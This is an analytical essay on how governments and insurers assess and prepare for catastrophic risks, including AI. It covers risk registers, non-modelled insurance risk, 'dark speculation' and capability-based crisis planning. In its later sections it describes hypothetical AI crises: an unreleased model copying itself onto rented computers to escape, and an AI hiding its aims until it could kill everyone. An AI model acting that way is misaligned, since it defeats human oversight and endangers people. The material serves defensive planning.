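Switzerland has partly addressed this problem by adding a second chart that shows each hazard's expected loss in francs. In the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Katastrophen und Notlagen Schweiz 2025*, a pandemic and a major power cut are both expected about once in 30 years. But the expected loss from the pandemic is about 8.8 billion francs a year, about 34 times the 260 million for the power cut, and that difference is hard to see on a grid.

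The Swiss method can still undercount deaths in the largest disasters. Experts can enter an exact figure or choose one of eight classes, the highest of which is "over 10,000". The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National risk analysis methodology* (2026) counts that class as 17,000 deaths. If experts chose it for a disaster that killed a million people, the calculation would include less than 2% of the deaths.

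### Hazards that appear only in a mild form

Officials can leave a catastrophe out of a risk ranking by choosing a milder scenario to score. Hilton quotes the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who told a parliamentary committee in 2011 how Britain had chosen its worst case for influenza. The true worst case was a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those who caught it, but officials thought this "almost unpreparable for". They used the Spanish flu of 1918 instead because the health service could plan for it at a reasonable cost.

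That is a sensible way to decide how many hospital beds to prepare. But Hilton objects that officials then use the same scenarios to compare how dangerous the risks are, so a danger can look smaller because the government could not cope with it. The scenarios may not be comparable either. Hilton found that the financial crisis in the 2020 register seemed to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging than the one in other government estimates.

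Swiss officials describe three versions of every hazard, called significant, major and extreme. They score only the major one, to compare hazards at the same intensity. They only outline the extreme version, which would be catastrophic for the whole country.

As a result, the meteorite on the Swiss list is only 20 metres across. The volcanic eruption happens elsewhere in Europe, and its ash restricts flights for several days. In the terrorist attack, people are infected with smallpox at a travel fair, and the outbreak ends within 90 days. The list therefore covers asteroids, volcanoes and biological weapons, but only in forms that could not threaten civilisation. Boyd and Wilson point out that neither the Swiss nor the British assessment mentioned the roughly 1 in 625 yearly chance of an eruption somewhere in the world on the scale of Tambora in 1815, which could devastate global agriculture.

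The Swiss also keep deliberate attacks on a separate chart. They judge that attackers are too unpredictable, and past cases too few, for a reliable probability, so they score how plausible an attack is on a scale from 1 to 5. This avoids inventing a frequency, but the office warns that the plausibility scores are not comparable with the frequencies on the other chart. A government therefore could not use the two charts to decide whether to spend more on natural pandemics or on biological attacks.

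### Boyd and Wilson's six invented risks

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson tested in 2023 how much a ranking depends on the assumptions behind it. They invented six risks with different probabilities and death tolls, and ranked them by expected deaths. They then changed four things:

- the scenario, which was either challenging or the worst case
- the period, which was either one year or 50 years
- the discount rate on future harm, which was either 0% or 3%
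- the rule for making the decision

The order of the risks changed in seven of the eight analyses. The risks were invented for the demonstration, so this doesn't show how often real rankings would change. But the public has rarely been asked about the assumptions in a real assessment, and many readers don't know what those assumptions are.

The period and the discount rate matter most when a danger is growing or shrinking. If each risk's expected harm stays the same from year to year, changing either one multiplies every total by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Suppose instead, using invented figures, that floods cause 20 expected deaths a year, while a new technology causes none for 20 years and 40 a year after that.

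| Period and discount rate | Floods | New technology | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 20 | 0 | floods |
| 50 years, no discount | 1,000 | 1,200 | new technology |
| 50 years, 3% discount | 515 | 434 | floods |

An assessment that covers a short period is especially likely to leave out risks from new technologies. British officials shortened the period their assessment covered from five years to two in 2019, so when Hilton wrote, it left out emerging risks more than two years away.

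Boyd and Wilson also read five real national risk assessments and found that they appeared to include few global catastrophes, if any. Norway's said in one sentence that a large eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but did not follow up the worldwide consequences. Boyd and Wilson's rough estimates put several existential risks above the usual hazards, even when they looked only one year ahead and counted only people alive today.

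Those estimates depend on the same disputed probabilities as everyone else's. Boyd and Wilson make a more modest argument that doesn't depend on them, that a government can only debate whether to spend money on a danger if somebody has put it on the list and described it. They would replace the grid with a ranking by expected harm, and give the public an online tool for changing the assumptions and seeing how the order changes.

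### One solar storm, two probabilities

Some of the figures already in national risk assessments are very uncertain, which weakens any argument from officials that global catastrophes are too uncertain to list. In *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, published in 2023 by the Zurich research centre CSS, Kevin Kohler compared how nine European countries and the reinsurer Swiss Re assessed five cross-border hazards. He found notable differences in their estimates of likelihood and impact, although the countries face similar risks from these hazards.

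His most striking example is a solar storm, which can damage satellites and power grids by disturbing the Earth's magnetic field. The 2015 Swiss assessment put the yearly chance of a very strong storm at 1 in 80, but the 2020 edition put it at 1 in 1,700 for a storm of the same strength. Boyd and Wilson report that the change followed a new mathematical analysis, and that later tree-ring evidence suggests such storms might be much more common than previously thought.

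The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Sonnensturm* (2020) estimates the economic damage from this storm at about 1.8 billion francs. If the annual chance is 1 in 80, the expected loss would be about 22 million francs a year, and if it is 1 in 1,700, about 1 million. The strength of past storms is also uncertain, and *Sonnensturm* (2026) reports that estimates for the great storm of 1859 differ by a factor of two. The 2026 edition also says a similar storm today would cost the United States $0.6–2.6 billion, which is almost certainly a mistake for the $0.6–2.6 trillion given in the 2020 edition.

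The Swiss estimate for volcanic eruptions was 1 in 70,000, and the British estimates were between 1 in 20 and 1 in 4. Some of that gap is probably real, because Britain is much closer to Iceland and the two countries' estimates may cover different eruptions.

The Swiss list includes solar storms despite an error of a factor of 21, so uncertainty alone is a poor reason to leave other dangers off it. Astronomers have at least observed smaller storms, though, and estimates of the risk from AI differ by much more, which is a reason to mark some entries as much less reliable than others.

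### What COVID-19 showed

According to Kohler, Covid was worse than the most severe pandemic scenario in most national assessments, even though it killed fewer than 0.6% of the people it infected. He found that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories that roughly matched the damage it did.

Britain's mistake was instead to plan for one particular virus, influenza, although a pandemic was already at the top of its risk ranking. Its 2017 register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza, more than Covid later caused there, but only up to 100 from other emerging infectious diseases. The Department of Health's 2011 influenza strategy discussed isolating the sick and possibly closing schools, but not lockdowns.

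The civil servants Hilton interviewed thought the 2017 estimates had been reasonable given the evidence at the time. Hilton disagrees, because several publications had already warned that diseases other than influenza could kill millions. In 2016, for example, the World Economic Forum wrote that a disease like SARS could kill tens of millions. Officials had relied mainly on recent outbreaks, so the record they used was again too short. Similarly, they added volcanic ash to the assessment only in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland had disrupted flights, although a much larger Icelandic eruption in the 1780s was well documented.

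The first report of the UK COVID-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended that officials stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range, including long-term risks and combinations of risks. It also recommended that the Cabinet Office, rather than a single department, lead preparations for emergencies that affect the whole of society.

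By 2026 the government had changed some of this. It now gives priority in the register to "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, with a 5–25% chance over five years. It again assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two. The government also says it prepares for consequences that many disasters share. In June, the UK Health Security Agency published its own assessment of health threats, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026).

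The basic method is much the same, though. The published register still uses reasonable worst cases, and its impact scale still stops at 5. The scenario for disease X assumes that up to half the population falls ill, the same share as for influenza in the 2017 register. The guide does warn that the true share could be higher or lower, and the classified assessment may include more scenarios than the public one.

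### Why officials leave these risks out

Hilton draws on interviews, mostly held before Covid, with twelve current and former civil servants. They described a system that rewards attention to immediate problems. One former official said that when budgets fall, it is natural to put immediate needs first. Others said decision-makers would not engage unless officials could show them a concrete and imminent danger. Governments also tend to prepare heavily for a disaster that has just happened and then let the spending fall.

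Another obstacle is that no department is responsible for these risks. Britain assigns each risk to one department, which works well for floods. But a disaster that cut off food, power and medicine together would concern almost every department, so each could reasonably expect another to lead. When Hilton wrote, the central team that ran the assessment could help departments understand it, but nobody checked that their plans were adequate. Departments may also exaggerate or play down a risk to change its priority. Hilton wanted an independent chief risk officer to oversee the process. Boyd and Wilson (2021) similarly argued for a central body in New Zealand, free of party politics and accountable for its work.

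The best reason for leaving an unmodelled risk out of a ranking is to avoid false precision. A minister who sees a risk plotted on a grid may well assume that good data support its position. Hilton reports that companies that still estimate likelihoods warn their staff not to rely on very uncertain ones, and the Swiss office says its detailed scenarios help guard against "spurious precision".

But leaving a risk out can also require a precise judgement, even when there is little evidence to base it on. Britain's assessment listed only scenarios with a yearly chance above 1 in 100,000. To exclude an unmodelled risk on those grounds, assessors have to decide that its chance is lower than that, and Hilton calls such estimates "extremely speculative".

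The likelihood threshold is also high for the worst disasters. In the earlier hypothetical ranking, a disaster with a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing five billion people would account for 25,000 expected deaths a year. That is fifty times as many as the epidemic, but the disaster would be too unlikely to list. Hilton notes that British regulators ask nuclear power stations to keep the risk of killing any one member of the public below 1 in 100,000 a year. A disaster just too unlikely for the list could expose everyone in the country to nearly that level of risk at once.

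The European Commission recommends a better admission test, under which national assessments would include any risk with a likely impact above 0.6% of national income, however rare. It also recommends looking 25 to 35 years ahead if possible. Officials can apply the test without estimating a probability, but they still need a way to exclude far-fetched scenarios. To avoid false precision, they could follow a 2012 review for the British government and publish a score for the quality of the evidence next to each estimate.

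### The American assessment of six hazards

The United States has gone further than most countries in making officials look at the largest risks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. Homeland Security officials asked a research centre run by RAND to do the work. Willis and colleagues assessed six hazards: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes, extreme climate change, and asteroid and comet impacts.

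This approach solves the problem of which hazards to include, because officials chose them for how much harm they could do. The Act also made two named officials responsible for coordinating the work. When Willis and colleagues could not estimate a hazard's likelihood, they kept it in the assessment without a number and described how the catastrophe might happen, what affects the risk and how good the evidence is.

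They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade. It takes less evidence to judge the direction of a risk than its size. Someone can see that countries are building more nuclear weapons and abandoning treaties, and conclude that nuclear war has become more likely, without knowing whether the yearly chance is 0.1% or 1%. However, knowing the direction is not enough to set a budget, since a risk can double and still be tiny.

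The Act also requires plans for supplying basic necessities after a catastrophe. In March 2025 President Trump separately ordered officials to develop a national risk register that "quantifies" natural and deliberate dangers to American infrastructure, and to use the figures to inform federal budgets. Such a register may be useful for storms and cyberattacks, but if it includes only quantified risks, it will leave out the ones that Willis and colleagues could describe but not quantify.

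### Legal duties to assess AI risk

National registers contain little about catastrophes caused by AI. Britain's 2026 guide treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a slow and continuing problem like climate change. Officials assess chronic risks by a separate method. They also consider how AI could worsen sudden emergencies, for instance by making cyberattacks faster. The guide's list of the most significant risks has no entry for people losing control of an AI system.

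Lawmakers have instead given much of the job to the companies that build the systems. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show this by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code requires companies that sign it to both model and estimate these risks using "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods.

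California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law's definition of a catastrophe includes much smaller events than the one used by researchers who study global risks. It covers a single incident in which an AI model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage. Developers choose their own methods and thresholds, and must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

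There are good reasons not to write a method into law yet. Specialists still disagree about how to model these risks, and a law that required a poor method might be hard to change. But if each company chooses its own method, a regulator can't tell whether one company's low estimate reflects a safer model or more generous assumptions. The same difficulty arose in the dispute over altered influenza viruses.

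The Code also lets companies express a risk as a category such as "moderate" or as a position on a grid. A company could use a top category with no upper limit, as Britain does, and so give the same score to an AI system that might kill a thousand people and one that might kill everyone. Regulators could prevent this without choosing a model for the companies, by requiring them to state the largest harm they considered and list the scenarios they left out.

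## Preparing for disasters that no one has described

Regulators can make a company list the scenarios it left out of a risk assessment, but the list can't include disasters that no one has thought of. Insurers face a milder version of this problem. They must pay valid claims even for losses their models didn't predict, so they have to hold money to cover them.

### How insurers allow for gaps in their models

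Many insurers license catastrophe models from specialist firms. A hurricane model, for example, simulates many storms and estimates what each would cost the insurer. Two disasters in 2011 showed how much such models could leave out. Latchman (2014), who worked for the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, recalls that models of Japanese earthquakes were well established when the Tohoku earthquake struck in March, but that none of the widely available ones included tsunami damage. When Thailand flooded later that year, insurers could not buy a model of Thai floods.

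The Thai floods caused losses far outside the flooded areas. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a white paper by Oxford academics and people from the insurance industry, explains that many industrial estates stood on former rice fields and flooded together. Thailand had a quarter of the world market in hard drives, so companies abroad lost business when their suppliers closed, and some were insured against this. Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups called syndicates sell insurance, put its own losses at £1.4 billion. Natural catastrophes cost insurers more than $127 billion worldwide that year, according to Lloyd's *Catastrophe Modelling and Climate Change* (2014).

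In 2014 the Association of British Insurers published a guide to "non-modelled risk". According to Carrier Management, the term covers any source of catastrophe loss, outside life insurance, that a company's use of existing catastrophe models does not explicitly include. The guide divides these sources into four kinds.

| What the model omits | Example |
|---|---|
| A region or type of disaster | Floods in Thailand |
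| A secondary effect | The tsunami after an earthquake |
| A line of business | Ships and aircraft in an earthquake zone |
| A type of cover | Lost income when a supplier's factory floods |

Insurance Day's *Culture shift needed to benefit fully from new catastrophe modelling technologies* notes that the definition of non-modelled risk excludes uncertainty in a model's own results, which the association treats as a validation issue. If a model includes tsunamis but predicts only half the damage, the other half does not count as non-modelled risk, although the insurer still has to pay for it.

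To find gaps, firms review what they insure now and plan to insure later, go through past claims and consult experts. Latchman lists four ways to estimate the size of each gap: using expert judgement, using statistics, comparing a map of insured buildings with a map of likely flooding, or extending an existing model to cover the gap. Firms then add the result to the model they use to calculate how much capital they need.

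Many reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) are based in Bermuda, where the regulator checks these additions. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Return Guidelines* (2016) require firms to report a loading factor, which is the loss with all their adjustments divided by the loss without them, minus one. If a model predicts a $500 million storm loss and an insurer adds $100 million for flooding that the model omits, the loading factor is 20%. Small omissions can matter a great deal to the companies that cover the largest losses. In this example, the bill for a reinsurer that pays only the part above $450 million would triple, from $50 million to $150 million.

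The regulator also expects each firm to form its own view of risk instead of accepting a bought-in model unchanged. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, none of the major commercial models included flooding from Lake Pontchartrain. Several insurers raised their estimates of hurricane frequency after that season, before the modelling companies raised theirs in mid-2006.

Pandemics, wars and cyberattacks are harder to model than storms because they spread through networks and depend on human behaviour. Lloyd's says in *Non-Natural Catastrophe Exposure Management* (2024) that best practice is to make an estimate even when data are poor or missing. The syndicate should make an assumption, write it down and justify it. Someone should be responsible for each expert judgement, other experts should challenge it, and the syndicate should review it at least once a year. Lloyd's also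 recommends using a range of scenarios so that no single one dominates, whereas Britain's public risk register uses a single reasonable worst case.

All of this works best for gaps that somebody has noticed. Insurers protect themselves against the others more crudely, by limiting how much they promise to pay. If a syndicate's policies on Thai factories pay out a combined maximum of $300 million, it cannot lose more than that on them, whether the cause is a flood or something nobody has imagined. The syndicate can set this limit without knowing how likely any disaster is. A government can't protect its citizens this way, because limiting insurance payments leaves the rest of the loss with the victims.

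### When many firms trust the same model

A mistake in a model is more dangerous when everyone uses that model. Suppose ten insurers each use a different model, and each model has an independent 5% chance of badly underestimating a certain disaster. If the disaster happened, an average of 0.5 insurers would be short of money, and the others could go on selling cover. If all ten used the same model, the average would still be 0.5, but there would be a 5% chance that all ten were short at once.

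The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party sees the widespread use of similar models as one cause of the 2008 financial crisis. Credit rating agencies had made much the same models standard across the mortgage industry, so the models' assumptions failed everywhere at once. Regulation can have a similar effect if officials scrutinise unfamiliar models more closely than familiar ones. Buying a second model may help less than a firm expects, since two models fitted to the same historical data can share errors. In software experiments, programmers who worked independently on the same task made similar mistakes in the same places.

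The working party designed a scorecard to help firms notice the danger. A firm rates itself from 0 to 5 on ten factors, multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results and divides by five. The weights add up to 100, so the score runs from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). Because few data exist on past failures of this kind, the weights come from expert opinion, simulations and a pilot experiment with underwriters, the people who decide which risks to insure and at what price. The three factors with the highest weight, 14 each, are the diversity of models, the spread of risks that the firm insures, and how far competition pushes prices below the models' recommended prices.

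The scorecard measures the diversity of models by their entropy. If each of *n* models has a share *x* of the influence on the firm's decisions, then

diversity = −Σ *x* ln *x* ÷ ln *n*

Model diversity equals 1 when all the models count equally and 0 when only one counts. In the white paper's fictional example, a company uses three models, one with five times the influence of each of the others. Its model diversity is 0.72, which gives it a rating of 3. The company's total score improves over a year, falling from 61.6 to 57.8. New model suppliers lower the score by 4.4 points, but concentrating on fewer kinds of risk raises it by 2.8.

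The working party advises against using the scorecard for regulation, because firms would learn to improve their scores without reducing the danger. The measure of diversity also fails to detect a hazard that all of a firm's models omit. Before 2011, a firm that gave equal weight to three models of Japanese earthquakes would have earned the best possible rating, even if all three omitted tsunamis.

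### Dark speculation

Comparing models cannot reveal a disaster that all of them omit, so somebody has to imagine it. Carpenter and colleagues want institutions to do this routinely for advanced AI, in a process they call dark speculation. An agency writes a detailed scenario, such as a terrorist using AI to design a nerve agent and exposing 5,000 people to it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency combines these figures with estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the result and begins another round. Each round moves a disaster from the unimagined group to the imagined one, and the disaster joins the observed group if it ever happens.

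The idea is based on the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program's exercise about a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, in which insurers estimated their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and the medical costs of injured workers. The exercise is a precedent for only half of the underwriters' job, because insurers did not have to estimate how likely the attack was.

The total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from every catastrophe in it. Both the number of catastrophes and the size of each loss are random. If the size of the losses does not depend on how often catastrophes happen, the expected loss per year is the average number of catastrophes per year times the average loss from each. A catastrophe that happens once in 50 years on average and costs $100 billion therefore adds $2 billion to the expected loss per year.

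Carpenter and colleagues compare the full process with an analyst who does not speculate and may not notice an imagined risk. If the analyst has a 25% chance of noticing it, they miss $1.5 billion of the $2 billion on average. In general, the shortfall is the chance of missing the risk times its frequency times its average loss. The analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary. The advantage of speculating is largest in the early rounds, because other analysts may gradually learn about the same dangers. The agency should stop when another round would cost more than it is likely to be worth.

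These results come from a formal model, and nobody has yet tested the process with real teams on AI risks. The main result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the model measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimates rather than the true expected cost. If the catastrophe actually happens only once in 500 years, its expected cost is $0.2 billion a year, and the analyst who counted $0.5 billion is much closer than the underwriters who said $2 billion. The model allows for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes that those errors average out to zero.

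The underwriters who estimate a disaster's frequency must be independent of the team that writes the scenario, because people who have spent weeks making a disaster convincing may find it hard to give it a frequency close to zero. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the process can make matters worse. Carpenter and colleagues show that an exaggerated estimate could push the total over a "red line" at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

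The detail in the scenarios makes the damage easier to estimate, but it also makes the likelihood harder to judge. The chance of a bomb on that corner of Atlanta at that hour is practically zero, so the underwriters have to judge how often something similar would happen. Their answer depends on whether "similar" means a bomb in Atlanta, a radioactive bomb anywhere in America or any attack with radioactive material. If the agency later adds a scenario set in Chicago, it could count the same danger twice.

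Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that scenario writers may favour dramatic or familiar events. They also point out that publishing scenarios could help attackers, and that an AI system with harmful aims might choose methods that people had not discussed. Keeping some scenarios secret would reduce these dangers but make it harder for outsiders to correct mistakes.

### Planning by capability

Dark speculation uses scenarios to reach a probability. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) also start from scenarios in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, but they ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. Like robust decision making, their method is a way to find choices that help in many futures without ranking the futures by likelihood.

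They begin with four classes of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This forces planners to consider cases they might otherwise have skipped. They then list 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system's computing power.

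Raters decide whether each capability would meet a need in the scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score, from 1 to 3, how much it would help and how much it would harm others.

In one of the paper's scenarios, an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. A government would have to detect the escape, know which agency was in charge and have the legal power to make the cloud company shut the computers down. That legal power clearly meets a need, and it might change the course of the crisis if the model has no other copies. A rater might decide that nothing could replace it. Shutting down the computers could also interrupt a hospital's records or a bank's payments, so the rater would score that harm separately. Finally, the rater would ask whether officials could obtain the power in time. If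 they would need a new law and the model could spread within hours, they have to prepare beforehand.

The government then chooses a rule and counts the scenarios in which each capability satisfies it.

| Rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do no harm | It helps and costs only money and effort |
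| Load-bearing | It helps and nothing can replace it |
| Worst case | It helps and nothing can replace it, in an existential scenario |

In a pilot, getting government institutions to act together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for ranking capabilities. If a larger study found the same, a government could start with these capabilities before deciding how cautious to be. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive help. Getting institutions to act together was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off an AI system already in use was decisive in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

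The pilot is weak evidence for any particular ranking because the research team did the ratings itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. The method also cannot be used to decide how much to spend, since it leaves out what each capability costs. Still, naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking that it can reach AI companies and foreign regulators are sensible first steps because they would be cheap.

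Other fields already have similar measures. Mengesha, in the earlier paper that proposed a registry of crisis plans, cites the International Health Regulations, which set deadlines for reporting signs of an outbreak. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for nuclear incidents, so that during an emergency countries do not have to agree on what a warning means. Britain already tests its general readiness. In 2026 the government assessed 23 national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a team look for weaknesses in the results.

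The choice of scenarios can still distort the list of capabilities. The United States derived a list of target capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so whatever helped against terrorists looked useful in most of them. Weighting the scenarios equally does not prevent this, because a crisis that appears in several versions counts several times.

### Vivid stories and missing parts

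A disaster described in detail is easier to picture than a vague one, so it may seem more likely, even though every added detail makes it less likely. This may be partly why the disease specialists David Manheim interviewed changed their minds about an outbreak that kills a billion people. Dark speculation is especially prone to this effect because its underwriters have to read the story before they judge its frequency. As a precaution, they could first estimate the frequency of the general kind of event, and see the story only when they estimate the damage. Planning by capability needs no estimate of frequency, but people can still choose a gripping story for the library over a duller one.

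General preparations can also miss what is needed for a specific threat. Mirror bacteria might require drugs that do nothing against other diseases, and even an excellent emergency phone network would not replace them. In the AI pilot, the global catastrophes in the library called for nine of the 13 rated capabilities. The other four were needed only in existential scenarios, so planners who had prepared only for the global catastrophes would have missed them. All four were ways of containing an AI system by cutting off its computing power, the model itself, its use or the infrastructure around it.

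Buying the most widely useful capabilities first can leave a response incomplete. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute. If a response needs all 12, a government with 11 of them may be no better protected than one with none. Even with all 12, the whole response has only a 28% chance of working if each capability has an independent 90% chance. Widely useful capabilities are still worth having for other crises, but the number of them is a poor measure of safety from the worst one.

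Some extinction risks would allow no response. Vacuum decay would arrive without warning, and an AI system might hide its aims until it could kill everyone at once. Extra capital would not help either, because no one would survive to make a claim. Mengesha thinks governments have neglected crisis response, but agrees that prevention is the better investment against existential risk. Response and prevention overlap when a disaster develops in stages. For example, cutting off an escaped AI system early might prevent extinction. To decide how much to spend on each, planners could estimate the time in each scenario between the first detectable sign and the point after which nothing would help.
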